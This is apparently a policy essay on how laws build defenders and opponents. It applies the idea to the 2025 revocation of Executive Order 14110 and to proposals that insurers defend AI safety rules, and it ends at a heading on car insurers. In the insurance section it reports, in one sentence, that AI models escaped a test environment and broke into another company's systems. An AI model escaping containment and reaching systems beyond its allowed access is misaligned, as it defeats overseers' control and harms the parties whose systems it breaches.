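# Policy feedback and constituency-building as routes to durable AI safeguards

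## How policies create their own defenders and opponents

Policy feedback is the effect of an existing policy on later politics, through the interests, beliefs and government capacities that the policy creates. A public pension gives retired people an income to protect and gives the agency that pays it a reason to support it. A pollution rule imposes costs on factory owners, which gives them a reason to oppose it. Political scientists use the concept to explain why some laws survive a change of government and others do not. They call feedback self-reinforcing when it strengthens support for a policy and makes repeal harder, and self-undermining when it weakens that support or strengthens the policy's opponents.

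Governments have begun to ask frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to test their systems, report dangers and guard against misuse. These safeguards need to be durable, meaning that they stay in force and keep affecting behavior, especially after a change of government. One proposed way to achieve this is to build a constituency of people or organizations with a continuing stake in the policy and the means to defend it. It is not yet clear whether AI safeguards can acquire one, and most of the evidence on how constituencies form comes from pensions and health insurance, which are very different from AI regulation.

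### From the tariff to Civil War pensions

The idea goes back to E. E. Schattschneider, a political scientist who studied how American industries lobbied over the tariff and wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics." Few political scientists followed this up for decades. Most used interests and parties to explain policy. Hugh Heclo reversed this approach in a 1974 study of the British and Swedish welfare states, arguing that governments always build on earlier policy, even when they repudiate it. A group of scholars that included Theda Skocpol began using the phrase "policy feedback" in the late 1980s.

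Skocpol's 1992 book *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* developed the idea by studying Civil War pensions. During the war, Congress promised pensions only to Union soldiers who could show that their service had disabled them. The Arrears Act of 1879 then let successful applicants collect back payments dating to the war years. Sven Wilson (2010), who followed more than 40,000 Union veterans through the pension records, credits that law with showing veterans' groups what they could win through political activity. The largest group, the Grand Army of the Republic, grew from 31,016 members in 1878 to 397,974 in 1889 and set up a committee in Washington to lobby on pensions. In 1887 Congress voted to cover all disabled veterans, whatever the cause, but President Grover Cleveland vetoed the bill. A similar rule became law in 1890 under Benjamin Harrison. By 1893 payments to veterans made up 41.6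 percent of federal spending.

Skocpol was interested in the order of events. The mass organization grew around the policy after it was in place, then enlarged it. Inside the government, the Pension Bureau similarly became one of the largest federal agencies and lobbied for its own program.

Civil War pensions favored groups with more political weight. In the 1880s officials grew lenient toward white veterans who had no wartime medical record, approving 68 percent of their first applications, compared with 28 percent for Black veterans in the same position. The same statute covered both groups, but Sven Wilson points out that neither party had much incentive to use pensions to court Black support. The program's growth also hurt the prospects of later social programs. Patronage and a thriving trade in pension lawyers gave it a reputation for fraud, which was probably exaggerated. The Social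 Security Administration's *Civil War Pensions* quotes Skocpol's conclusion that the records allow no exact count of fraudulent claims. Skocpol guessed that, of almost a million people drawing pensions in 1910, some thousands and perhaps tens of thousands had no right to one. Middle-class reformers still took the pensions as a warning, and their reaction held back federal social spending until the 1930s. Orloff and Skocpol's *Why Not Equal Protection?* compares this record with that of Britain, which had old-age pensions, health insurance and compulsory unemployment insurance before the First World War.

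A year after Skocpol's book, *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) set out a general scheme of two ways that policies shape politics. Policies provide resources and incentives, such as money, access to officials and a reason to organize. They also have interpretive effects, because people use the information policies provide to work out what their interests are and whom to credit or blame. Both kinds of effect can influence officials, interest groups or the mass public.

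Pierson was clear that opponents respond to incentives too. When they organize in response to an existing or proposed policy, political scientists call it countermobilization. An example from David Vogel, a historian of business lobbying, is a closer precedent for AI regulation than any pension program. The wave of federal regulation in the early 1970s covered many industries at once, and executives who had seen themselves as steelmakers or grocers began to see a common interest. They formed or revived organizations that represented business as a whole, including the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce.

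### How Social Security acquired its defenders

Social Security, the US federal old-age pension, is the standard example of self-reinforcing feedback. Congress created it in 1935 and financed it through payroll contributions. President Franklin Roosevelt expected contributors to feel they had earned their benefits, which he thought would make the program impossible to dismantle.

The feeling took time to develop. Social Security began monthly payments only in 1940, and during the Second World War it faced strong opposition inside and outside government, when few retired people were receiving benefits. Martha Derthick's 1979 study of the program describes how its knowledgeable, politically skilled administrators held off cutbacks in those years. After the war, they shaped the agenda of the advisory councils that periodically reviewed the program, and they lobbied Congress and successive presidents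 to expand it. They also lobbied for Medicare, the health insurance program for older people that Congress enacted in 1965. Wilbur Cohen, one of the architects, thought of each expansion as a slice that would eventually help make "a nice sandwich."

As benefits grew, recipients became more active in politics. Pensions gave older people income and, by letting them retire, free time, and people with more of both take more part in politics. Pensions also tied their well-being to decisions in Washington, which gave them more reason to pay attention. Parties and interest groups could now identify them by age as a bloc of voters. Andrea Campbell's research on older Americans found that over time they contacted officials, gave money and worked on campaigns at higher rates. Poorer retirees, who depend on the pension for more of their income, were more likely than richer ones to act with the program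 in mind. When politicians proposed cuts to Social Security and Medicare in the 1980s and 1990s, older people were the only age group to respond with surges of letters, and they helped defeat the proposals. In a later review of social policies in the United States and Europe, Campbell (2012) described a general pattern in which policies change people's capacities, interests and beliefs, and these changes shape later policy.

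Letters are easier to produce with an organization behind them, but most retirees have little reason to pay dues to a lobby, since they gain from its successes whether or not they pay. AARP, the American Association of Retired Persons, got around this by selling insurance that only members could buy. Before Medicare, it sold health insurance to older people, who had trouble getting it elsewhere. Afterward, it sold policies to cover what Medicare left out, so the gaps in Medicare's coverage helped fund Medicare's defense. Pierson argues that this niche produced a lobby for the elderly without equal in other countries. According to EconoFact's *Enacting Lasting Policies in an Era of Gridlock* (2021), AARP is now one of the few mass organizations that represent a broad cross-section of Americans.

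By the 1980s, Social Security's financing also protected it without any lobbying. Since 1939 the program had run on a pay-as-you-go basis, with each generation of workers paying the pensions of the one before. Any move to private accounts would have made current workers pay twice, once for their parents' retirement and once for their own. Pierson calls this lock-in and tests it by comparing the United States with Britain. Ronald Reagan could not privatize Social Security, but Margaret Thatcher achieved a large shift toward private pensions in Britain, where power had kept alternating between Labour and Conservative governments and no earnings-related scheme had matured.

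Most of these protections took decades to build. In its first years, Social Security had little protection beyond its own staff. A program enacted shortly before the other party takes power may never gain the protections that develop later.

### Five kinds of feedback

Later scholars have sorted the mechanisms into five broad kinds: economic returns, sociopolitical, informational, fiscal, and state capacity. Each can run in either direction.

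A policy's economic returns come from people and firms adapting to it. They buy equipment to suit it, learn its routines, coordinate with others who follow the same rule, and plan on its lasting. Each step makes switching harder, to the point where even firms that opposed a rule may prefer to keep it. Examples include the double payment in pension reform and the growth of American suburbs, which federal housing and transport policy encouraged after the Second World War. The suburbs then narrowed the government's options on issues as distant as energy and school desegregation. But returns can also be flat or falling. New urban highways may fill with traffic, leaving nearby residents with more pollution and no shorter journeys. And a government can easily drop a policy that has visible drawbacks and whose removal requires no heavy new investment, as with China's one-child policy.

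When people speak of constituencies, they usually have sociopolitical feedback in mind. Steady, concentrated benefits give recipients a sense of entitlement and give their organizations money and members. Concentrated losses strengthen opponents in the same way. European support for biofuels had both effects in turn. At first it united farmers, fuel manufacturers and environmental groups. As the consequences for land use and food prices became clearer, part of that coalition joined the opposition, and the European Union reduced its support but did not abolish it.

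Informational feedback depends on what voters and officials notice, and they can attend to only a few things at once. A policy that seems to work drops out of view and survives by default. It is safer still if the public thinks well of the recipients, for example because they paid into the program or fought in a war. A conspicuous failure can end this protection quickly, and stigma attached to the recipients can weaken it over time, as happened with US cash welfare before Congress ended the old program in 1996. Pierson takes two conditions for any public reaction from Douglas Arnold, a scholar of Congress. People have to notice an outcome, which Arnold calls visibility, and they have to be able to trace it to a government decision and to somebody who made that decision. The Obama administration's 2009 stimulus lacked visibility. It included a large payroll tax cut for the middle class, but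 EconoFact reports that by the 2010 elections few Americans knew they had received one.

Fiscal feedback depends on where the money comes from. A dedicated tax keeps a program out of annual budget fights, as payroll contributions long did for Social Security. But relying on that tax worked against the program in the years before the 1977 and 1983 reforms, when revenue shortfalls pushed Congress to act. Growing programs can also crowd out other spending. Medicare's framers had hoped to extend it gradually to the whole population, and the rapid rise in its costs after 1965 was a major reason they failed.

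State capacity covers the people who carry out a policy. An agency with a clear task, enough money and the right skills avoids the kind of failure that invites repeal, and it makes further laws more feasible. EconoFact gives the example of the tradable pollution permits of the 1980s, which left behind infrastructure and expert officials that later proposals to cap carbon emissions could draw on. An agency without the means to do its task damages its own reputation and the program's. Indifferent administrators also weaken a program. Congress eliminates old tax breaks more readily than old spending programs. Jake Haselswerdt, who studied the difference, suggests this is partly because spending programs have entrenched officials with allies in Congress, while Treasury officials dislike tax breaks of any age.

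Several of these effects usually operate at once, and the balance between them decides the outcome. Studies of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, found that its parts moved different groups in opposite directions and the effects on overall support roughly cancelled out. Jacobs and Mettler observe in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics* that feedback sometimes does not appear at all. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, who edited a 2019 issue of The ANNALS on the subject, think polarization has made helpful feedback harder to get.

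### How a policy can weaken itself

Most early research studied programs that had lasted, which made self-reinforcement look typical. In *When Policies Undo Themselves*, Jacobs and Weaver (2014) proposed three mechanisms by which a policy can make its own replacement more likely.

Policies can create opponents by imposing losses that organized interests did not foresee. A group may let a law pass because the early costs are small, or because nobody can tell what the final compromise will do. Leah Stokes, who studied clean-energy laws in American states, calls this the "fog of enactment." Electric utilities and fossil fuel companies stepped up their opposition once they understood what the laws could cost them, and in several states they got the laws reversed. This uncertainty is greatest for complicated laws on new subjects with no record elsewhere to learn from, which includes most AI legislation.

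Jacobs and Weaver's next mechanism combines politicians' ambition with voters' loss aversion. People weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, so an opposition party can benefit from drawing attention to the people a policy hurts, even when it helps more people than it hurts. Republican leaders did this with the Affordable Care Act for years. Loss aversion can also protect a policy, but only after people have something to lose and believe they might lose it. Approval of the act was higher in states that had used it to expand Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, than in states that had not, and this gap opened only after the 2016 election made repeal a serious threat.

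The remaining mechanism is the growth of alternatives. Discontent gives a policy's losers a reason to fund the search for a replacement, and the policy is in more danger once a workable one exists. The 2017 attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act narrowly failed, largely because Republicans could not agree on a substitute that would leave fewer than twenty million people without coverage. A regulation that nobody depends on for income or medical care lacks this protection, because repealing it without a replacement is workable. Daugbjerg and Bazzan, in *When negative feedback becomes self-undermining*, have since extended this argument from social policy to the termination of an instrument of environmental regulation.

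### Who has a reason to organize

James Q. Wilson, another American political scientist, offered a simpler way to predict who will fight over a policy. In *Political Organizations* (1973), and later in a widely used textbook, he distinguished four kinds of politics by whether people expect a policy's costs to fall on a few or on many, and whether they expect its benefits to go to a few or to many.

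| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall on a few | Interest-group politics: two organized sides fight, as unions and employers do over labor law | Entrepreneurial politics: organized opponents face a scattered public, as with car safety rules |
| Costs spread over many | Client politics: organized beneficiaries meet little resistance, as with farm subsidies | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organize, as with the original Social Security Act |

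The reasoning is that people and companies are more likely to organize around a policy when each has a lot at stake. A company that faces a large compliance bill will hire lobbyists, while a citizen whose air becomes slightly cleaner will not, and may never notice the difference. Laws with scattered beneficiaries and concentrated costs do pass, but they tend to need an entrepreneur, meaning a legislator, campaigner or journalist who takes up the cause, and often a scandal or disaster as well.

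AI safety rules belong in the entrepreneurial cell. The costs of testing, documentation and delay fall on a handful of frontier developers, each of which knows roughly what it is paying and employs people to deal with governments. The benefit, a lower chance of serious accidents or misuse, is spread over everyone, including foreigners and people not yet born, who have no vote. Unlike cleaner air, a reduced risk of catastrophe fails both of Arnold's conditions, because nobody can see an accident that did not happen or trace its absence to a reporting requirement. The table therefore implies that such rules may pass while the public is alarmed and a politician is championing them, but that once the alarm fades, the compliance costs will continue and the rules will have a few steady opponents and hardly anyone whose job or income depends on keeping them.

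This prediction is best treated as a default, because Pierson's two objections to typologies like Wilson's both apply to AI laws. The first is that a single policy has several features that matter politically. One AI law can at once burden developers, fund an agency and create paid work for auditors. The second is that feedback rarely acts apart from parties and institutions, so the governing party's attitude may matter more than where the law falls in the typology.

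Policy designers can also try to change the default. Social Security began with costs and benefits spread across much of the workforce and ended up with one of the strongest lobbies in the country. Proposals to give AI safeguards a constituency rest on the hope of a similar shift. If insurers, auditors, government buyers, public testing staff or injured people with a right to sue had a concentrated stake in the rules, part of the policy would move into the interest-group cell. Developers would still fight it, but these groups would have a reason to defend it.

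The main American measures this applies to were introduced within about fifteen months. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and eight more followed in September. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed agencies to set reporting requirements for the most powerful models. Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, in November 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in 2025. In March 2024 the White House budget office issued a memo on federal agencies' use of AI, and that autumn it issued another on their AI purchases. In California, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest models,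 in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. When Biden left office in January 2025, the oldest federal measure had been in place for eighteen months.

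## Why the revocation of Executive Order 14110 met little organized resistance

Executive Order 14110 was the broadest of these federal measures, and a new president could revoke it without anyone's consent. Trump did so within hours of taking office, which ended the reporting duties the order had imposed on frontier developers. Advocacy groups protested, but there is little sign that any industry, profession or large membership organization campaigned to save it.

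What supporters of AI safeguards should do next depends on why the order fell. If it fell only because it was an executive order, they should ask Congress for a statute. But if it fell because hardly anyone had much to lose from its revocation, a statute with the same contents could be vulnerable to repeal too.

### What the order required

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, mostly with tasks for government agencies that had deadlines within a year. Its main direct requirement for AI developers relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model," roughly a large general-purpose model that could escape human control or make it much easier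 to build weapons of mass destruction or find and exploit software flaws. Until Commerce wrote a technical definition, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

These companies had to describe their training plans, explain how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The cutoff was 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would take about twelve days to reach the threshold for models.

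The order regulated AI companies lightly. It gave the government no power to stop a company from releasing a model. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report only the tests they had chosen to run. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

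Most of the other provisions required agencies to conduct studies or write documents. The Treasury had to write a report on AI and bank cybersecurity, the Council of Economic Advisers one on the labor market, and the Labor Department a set of best practices for employers. The White House budget office had to write rules for agencies' own use of AI. According to Defense One (2024), by July 2024 agencies acting under the order had issued those rules and a final regulation that applied nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programs.

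### Who gained from it

| Part of the order | Who stood to gain | What they would get |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large models and clusters | Federal security officials | Confidential information |
| NIST guidelines | Developers and testing firms | Free guidance, but no rule that anyone hire an outside tester |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Suppliers that screen their customers | Sales to scientists with federal grants |
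| Research and immigration | Academic scientists and foreign specialists | Computing time, at least four new research institutes, faster visa processing |
| Worker protection | Employees whose employers use AI | Reports, voluntary best practices, and guidance that existing wage law still applied |
| Agencies' own use of AI | Technical staff, chatbot vendors, people who receive public benefits | Jobs and authority, priority in federal security approval, checks on the systems that affect them |

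Some of these gains were substantial, but few depended on the order staying in force. A scientist with free computing time would worry more about the National Science Foundation's budget than about the order, which could not appropriate money. The order's closing provisions also said that it created no right enforceable in court against the government, so a veteran whose benefits were cut by an untested AI system could not use the order to challenge the agency.

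The officials who gained jobs or authority from the order worked for the president who revoked it, so they were badly placed to object. Social Security's administrators had defended their program from inside the government in the 1940s, but that program was established by statute. Outside groups could not point to a danger that the order's reporting rule had revealed, because companies filed their reports in confidence and the public learned very little about how the exchanges worked.

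The provision on synthetic DNA came closest to creating a constituency with a commercial interest. The order required the White House science office to write screening standards for companies that sell DNA sequences, and required agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy only from suppliers that met those standards. Compliant suppliers would have had a protected market to defend. But the science office had 180 days to write the standards and the funding agencies had another 180 to impose the condition, so it would have begun in late October 2024, less than three months before the revocation.

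### A promise made thirteen months ahead

Anyone with a stake in the order had public warning that it would be revoked. Trump promised at an Iowa rally in December 2023 to cancel it on "Day One" (The Washington Times, 2024). In their July 2024 platform, Republicans repeated the promise and called the order "dangerous," saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI (Fortune, 2024).

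Adam Thierer, a fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, thought Biden had invited this response by acting without Congress. In *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, he argued that the order had politicized AI policy and derailed growing bipartisan momentum for legislation. It is hard to know how much momentum there was, since Congress had passed no major AI safety law before the order either, but the order did give the Republican candidate something to campaign against.

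The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 67 executive orders and 11 memoranda. The AI order took up one line, fifty-ninth on the list, between an order on vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. The preamble attacked diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI.

The response was probably smaller because the document that revoked Executive Order 14110 also revoked orders on racial equity, environmental justice, drug prices and the job security of workers on federal service contracts. Civil rights groups and unions, which might have defended the AI order's sections on discrimination and work, had more direct losses to deal with that day.

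Trump followed up on January 23 with an order devoted to AI. It required three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies then had to suspend whatever conflicted with the new policy of promoting "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security," Fortune (2025) reported.

### Who objected, and to what

Several advocacy groups and think tanks issued statements objecting to the revocation, but all of them already favored regulation. Robert Weissman called it a "giant handout" to Trump's friends in the technology industry in Public Citizen's *Trump Revokes Biden’s EO on AI, Increasing Risk to Americans*. In the Center for American Progress' *CAP’s Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*, Nelson, who had run the White House science office under Biden, asked whether it had been too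 much to expect developers to be open about their safety tests. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, said there was no evidence that basic transparency had slowed AI down. Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the large technology companies, condemned the repeal and urged Congress to legislate.

The most organized response was a joint letter on January 30 to David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, and Mike Waltz, the national security advisor. A CNBC story on NBC Washington (2025) named the Consumer Federation of America, Mozilla, the Center for Digital Democracy and the National Consumer Law Center among the signers. They asked the White House to keep the rules requiring agencies to test AI systems before using them on the public, for example to prioritize veterans' medical care or review retirement benefits. This was the part of the order whose beneficiaries were easiest to identify. Those beneficiaries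 included retirees and veterans, the two groups with perhaps the best record of defending federal programs, but CNBC named none of their organizations among the signers. The passages it quoted also did not mention the reporting rule for frontier developers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI safeguards, was a natural defender of the order's requirement to share test results, but its response to the repeal was mild. In *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order*, MacKenzie noted that the requirement had ended and quoted the group's director on the "strong foundation" Trump had for AI policy.

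Supporters of the revocation were less restrained. NetChoice, a trade association, praised Trump the same day for ending Biden's "red tape wishlist." Its members include Amazon, Google and Meta, according to Quartz. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, told followers that Trump had restored proper limits on presidential emergency powers, The Washington Times (2025) reported. That complaint fits Biden's use of the Defense Production Act in the order. NetChoice (2025) was still objecting to Biden's policies in October 2025, when it sent the White House a comment with a section headed "Lingering Biden-Era Policies of Concern."

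Individual companies' positions were less clear. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* carried an Associated Press interview with Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale. He complained about the order's length but declined to name anything harmful in it, and he strongly agreed with parts of it. Neither that story nor CNBC's mentions unions, which may well have objected elsewhere but did not lead a visible fight.

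### How often presidents cancel earlier orders

Presidents can revoke earlier executive orders, but they usually leave them in place. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, Thrower (2017) studied revocations from 1937 to 2013 using survival analysis, which estimates how the risk of revocation changes over an order's life. The risk depended on both features fixed at signing and the later political climate.

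Extended to January 2021, those data cover nearly 6,500 orders, about 75 percent of which were never revoked. Excluding ceremonial orders, the average order had an 11 percent chance of being revoked in the next presidential term. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if one party had controlled both Congress and the White House when the order was signed. Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* suggests that orders written during conflict between the branches last longer because they are better made and more widely agreed on. Republicans controlled the House when Biden signed Executive Order 14110, so judged only by party control at signing, its chance of being revoked was slightly below average.

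These odds are a poor guide to what happens to a famous order, because most executive orders are obscure and very few feature in the other party's platform. But the base rate does show that the power to cancel an order rarely determines whether a president will use it.

What an order does also matters. Later presidents revoked 21 percent of the orders that directly released, moved or reassigned government property or staff, and 30 percent of the others. One explanation is that some outcomes are very hard to undo, so a successor gains little by cancelling the order that produced them. In 2015, for example, Barack Obama recalled certain military equipment from local police forces. The Defense Department scrapped much of what came back, and the National Guard in Michigan destroyed old armored vehicles in target practice. When Trump revoked the order in 2017, the police got none of the equipment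 back.

This differs from policy feedback, which works through people. If a president opens federal waters to drilling, the feedback comes from the oil companies that invest there, which will fight any attempt to close the waters again. The oil they have already pumped stays out of the ground whether or not anyone lobbies. A policy can have either kind of protection without the other.

Executive Order 14110 had little of this physical protection when Biden signed it. The classification of executive orders does not count a request for reports or recommendations as irreversible, because the order does not itself produce the final outcome. Biden's order consisted largely of such requests, which was typical of its time. Until the early 1950s most executive orders acted directly on government property or staff, but since the Reagan administration only about one in five has done so.

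None of these figures isolates the effect of organized beneficiaries. Thrower leaves the influence of interest groups on revocation as a question for future research, so the argument that a constituency helps protect an order has to rest on comparisons between particular orders.

### Testing the explanations

The most obvious explanation is the order's legal form. Trump could revoke it without a vote in Congress, so opponents had no legislators to lobby. This could explain the lack of resistance as well as the speed of the revocation, since even people who valued the order might have seen no point in organizing. If so, the lack of a campaign is weaker evidence than it seems that the order had no constituency.

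Other executive actions have survived a hostile president. In 2012 the Obama administration created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), which shielded from deportation many people who had come to the United States as children. Trump tried to end it in 2017. Recipients, universities and state governments sued, and in 2020 the Supreme Court ruled against the administration, partly for failing to properly consider how much people had come to rely on the program. Like Executive Order 14110, DACA had no statute of its own, but it had hundreds of thousands of recipients with jobs and homes at stake, and allies with the standing and money to go to court.

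The order's short life, just under fifteen months, is a weaker explanation. More time might have built support among the DNA suppliers and perhaps in the new AI offices inside agencies. The reporting rule would have kept burdening the same few companies each year without giving anyone outside government a stake in it. A pension program gains recipients as it ages, but the order's studies and guidelines needed less defense over time because agencies were finishing them. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that Biden's administration reported at the end of 2024 that agencies had met nearly all their deadlines. "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded," Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the Associated Press.

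On January 14, 2025, Biden signed an order to speed up the building of data centers. Trump took office six days later and left it in place, although it was newer than Order 14110 and was also an executive order from his rival. When asked about it, he said it sounded "like something that I would like." He replaced it in July with an order on the same subject. Being recent and being an executive order were not enough to get an order cancelled on the first day if its aims suited the new president and the industry.

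Several AI companies had promised in 2023 to test their models and accept outside scrutiny, and they could continue or stop once the duty lapsed. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House science official, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the country was now in a "live experiment" on whether companies would keep to such principles voluntarily. Industry approval helps explain why the revocation had support, but it cannot explain why so few people defended the order, because trade associations also oppose many rules that survive.

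The evidence suggests that the order's legal form made it easy to revoke, and that revoking it carried very little political risk because it had no constituency to defend it. People who stood to lose from the revocation had thirteen months to press the Trump campaign or ask Congress to put the reporting rule into law, but few had enough at stake to try. A single case cannot prove this explanation, especially since the president had already publicly promised to revoke the order.

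### What survived and what returned

The revocation ended the reporting of safety tests and halted the rules that agencies had proposed but not finished, but much of the rest stayed. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, told IAPP that the reports and recommendations would probably remain in place unless agencies replaced them. NIST's guidance was still available, and the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, stayed open. The health regulation also outlasted the order, since repealing a final rule requires a new rulemaking. The budget office's two memos on using and buying AI were in doubt from the start, and Wiley's lawyers expected the new administration to revisit them.

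The order was easy to cancel, but the published reports it had requested were hard to undo because state governments and companies could keep using them without federal enforcement. The reporting rule ended at once because it relied on the government to keep demanding information that companies had no reason of their own to supply.

Even some of the order's critics wanted part of that rule back. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, thought the order was vague and burdensome but considered basic monitoring of the top AI laboratories "essential for national security," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order* (2025). Sixteen months after the revocation, Trump moved in that direction with an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's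 new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and officials have no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

Government testing before release therefore returned even though no constituency had saved the earlier rule, and the new version is less demanding for developers. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president again stressed working with companies instead of regulating them when Trump signed a further order and announced an accord with the industry in September 2026. NetChoice had already criticized an earlier Trump order on AI and security, recalling that it had celebrated the end of Biden's order and warning that the new arrangement might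 not stay voluntary under a future president.

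## The case for making insurers the defenders of AI safety practices

An insurer that covers an AI developer loses money when the developer's systems injure people or damage property. It therefore has a reason to care how the developer tests and secures its models, and perhaps to oppose the repeal of rules that keep losses down. Executive Order 14110 gave no outside industry a similar stake. Insurers already employ lawyers and lobbyists, so they would not have to organize from scratch.

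The fullest versions of the argument come from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Cristian Trout, a researcher at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC, a startup that insures AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), would profit if policymakers adopted the idea, although Trout finished the main research before joining and without its funding. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue had already made the general case in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), arguing that private insurers are sometimes better than governments at gathering the information that safety standards require.

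### From liability to lobbying

Lawsuits, or the threat of them, make harm to strangers a cost for the developer, and an insurer takes on that cost in return for a premium. Weil (2026) argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the insurer can base the premium on what it observes before anything goes wrong, such as training compute, safety evaluation results and how widely the developer deploys its models. The insurer charges more when the evidence is thin, so a developer can lower its premium by being easier to inspect. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company, and a new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a fresh assessment. Weil prefers insurers to auditors whom developers choose and pay, because an insurer loses money when its assessment is wrong.

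Insurers have tools besides the premium. They can refuse to cover a developer that lacks certain safeguards, send inspectors, make the developer bear part of each loss, and reject a claim if the developer broke the policy's terms. Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* how this already works for smaller AI vendors. Corporate customers want a vendor to carry insurance, and the vendor has to adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it. Claims then produce data on losses, which help the insurer price the next policy and learn which precautions work.

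Insurance also weakens the developer's own incentive to be careful, since somebody else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts this and argues that insurers reduce harm overall only where firms were already taking too little care. Trout thinks frontier developers fit that description. They are racing each other for a huge market, and each pays the full cost of safety research that its rivals can copy. Each is also judgment-proof, meaning it could go bankrupt before it had paid for a large disaster, so damages beyond its assets do not deter it.

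Finally, Trout counts lobbying for stricter regulation among the ways insurers cut their losses. A rule that makes every developer adopt a precaution saves an insurer from persuading its clients one by one, and from losing them to a more lenient competitor. But insurers can also save money by lobbying for limits on liability. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people oppose such limits, and cites a study of the tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s that found little evidence that the insurance lobby had much influence on them. However, if insurers had so little influence over liability law, which is central to their business, it is less clear that they could save an AI safety rule.

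### How much of the harm an insurer would pay for

Suppose that each year a developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a $500 million loss and a 0.01 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. It buys an insurance policy that pays at most $1 billion.

| | Yearly chance | Society's expected loss | Insurer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million accident | 1% | $5 million | $5 million |
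| $1 trillion catastrophe | 0.01% | $100 million | $100,000 |
| Total | | $105 million | $5.1 million |

A premium based on the insurer's expected loss would reflect under 5 percent of the expected harm. The catastrophe accounts for 95 percent of society's expected loss but only 2 percent of the insurer's.

This also affects which rules the insurer would defend. A rule that halved the chance of the smaller accident would save it $2.5 million a year, while one that eliminated the risk of the catastrophe would save it $100,000, barely enough to pay a lobbyist. Doubling the policy limit to $2 billion would raise that saving to only $200,000.

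Weil concedes that extreme risks are unlikely to affect the premium, because a large enough disaster would bankrupt the insurer too. He argues that the same precautions reduce both extreme and smaller risks. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident involved weakened safeguards and poor containment, which Weil points out would also play a part in much worse scenarios. This overlap helps, but it leaves most of the gap between what a precaution is worth to society and what it is worth to the insurer. In the example, a precaution that halved both risks would be worth $52.5 million a year to society and $2.55 million to the insurer. If it cost $10 million, the insurer could not afford a discount large enough to persuade a developer to adopt it.

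Premiums could be much higher than expected losses. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout reports that they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe coverage. He expects that they would not offer much more than $500 million. Typical cyber insurance costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit. At 6 to 10 percent, the $1 billion policy in the example would cost $60 million to $100 million a year, which is close to society's expected loss. That might make a developer expand more slowly. But most of the premium would pay for the insurer's uncertainty and capital, and the developer could lower it by making a catastrophe less likely only if the insurer could measure the improvement.

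Both writers therefore want government to make coverage compulsory. Weil would set a minimum level of coverage, require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. For losses too large to insure, every frontier developer could owe a share of the cost of any catastrophe that one of them caused, and courts could award punitive damages after near misses. Trout's mandate would apply only to a few frontier developers and to named catastrophes, with limits of $2 billion or more. It would forbid insurers to exclude chemical, biological or nuclear harm and bar developers from using a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Trout thinks a broader mandate with limits around $100 million would achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the biggest companies would insure themselves.

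Trout prefers a mutual insurer, which its policyholders own. Mutuals have the best record of reducing losses, and no single developer would control the board. Because the developers would control it together, the mutual might restrain its most reckless member but would be unlikely to defend a regulation that all its members wanted to repeal.

### How car insurers saved a safety rule

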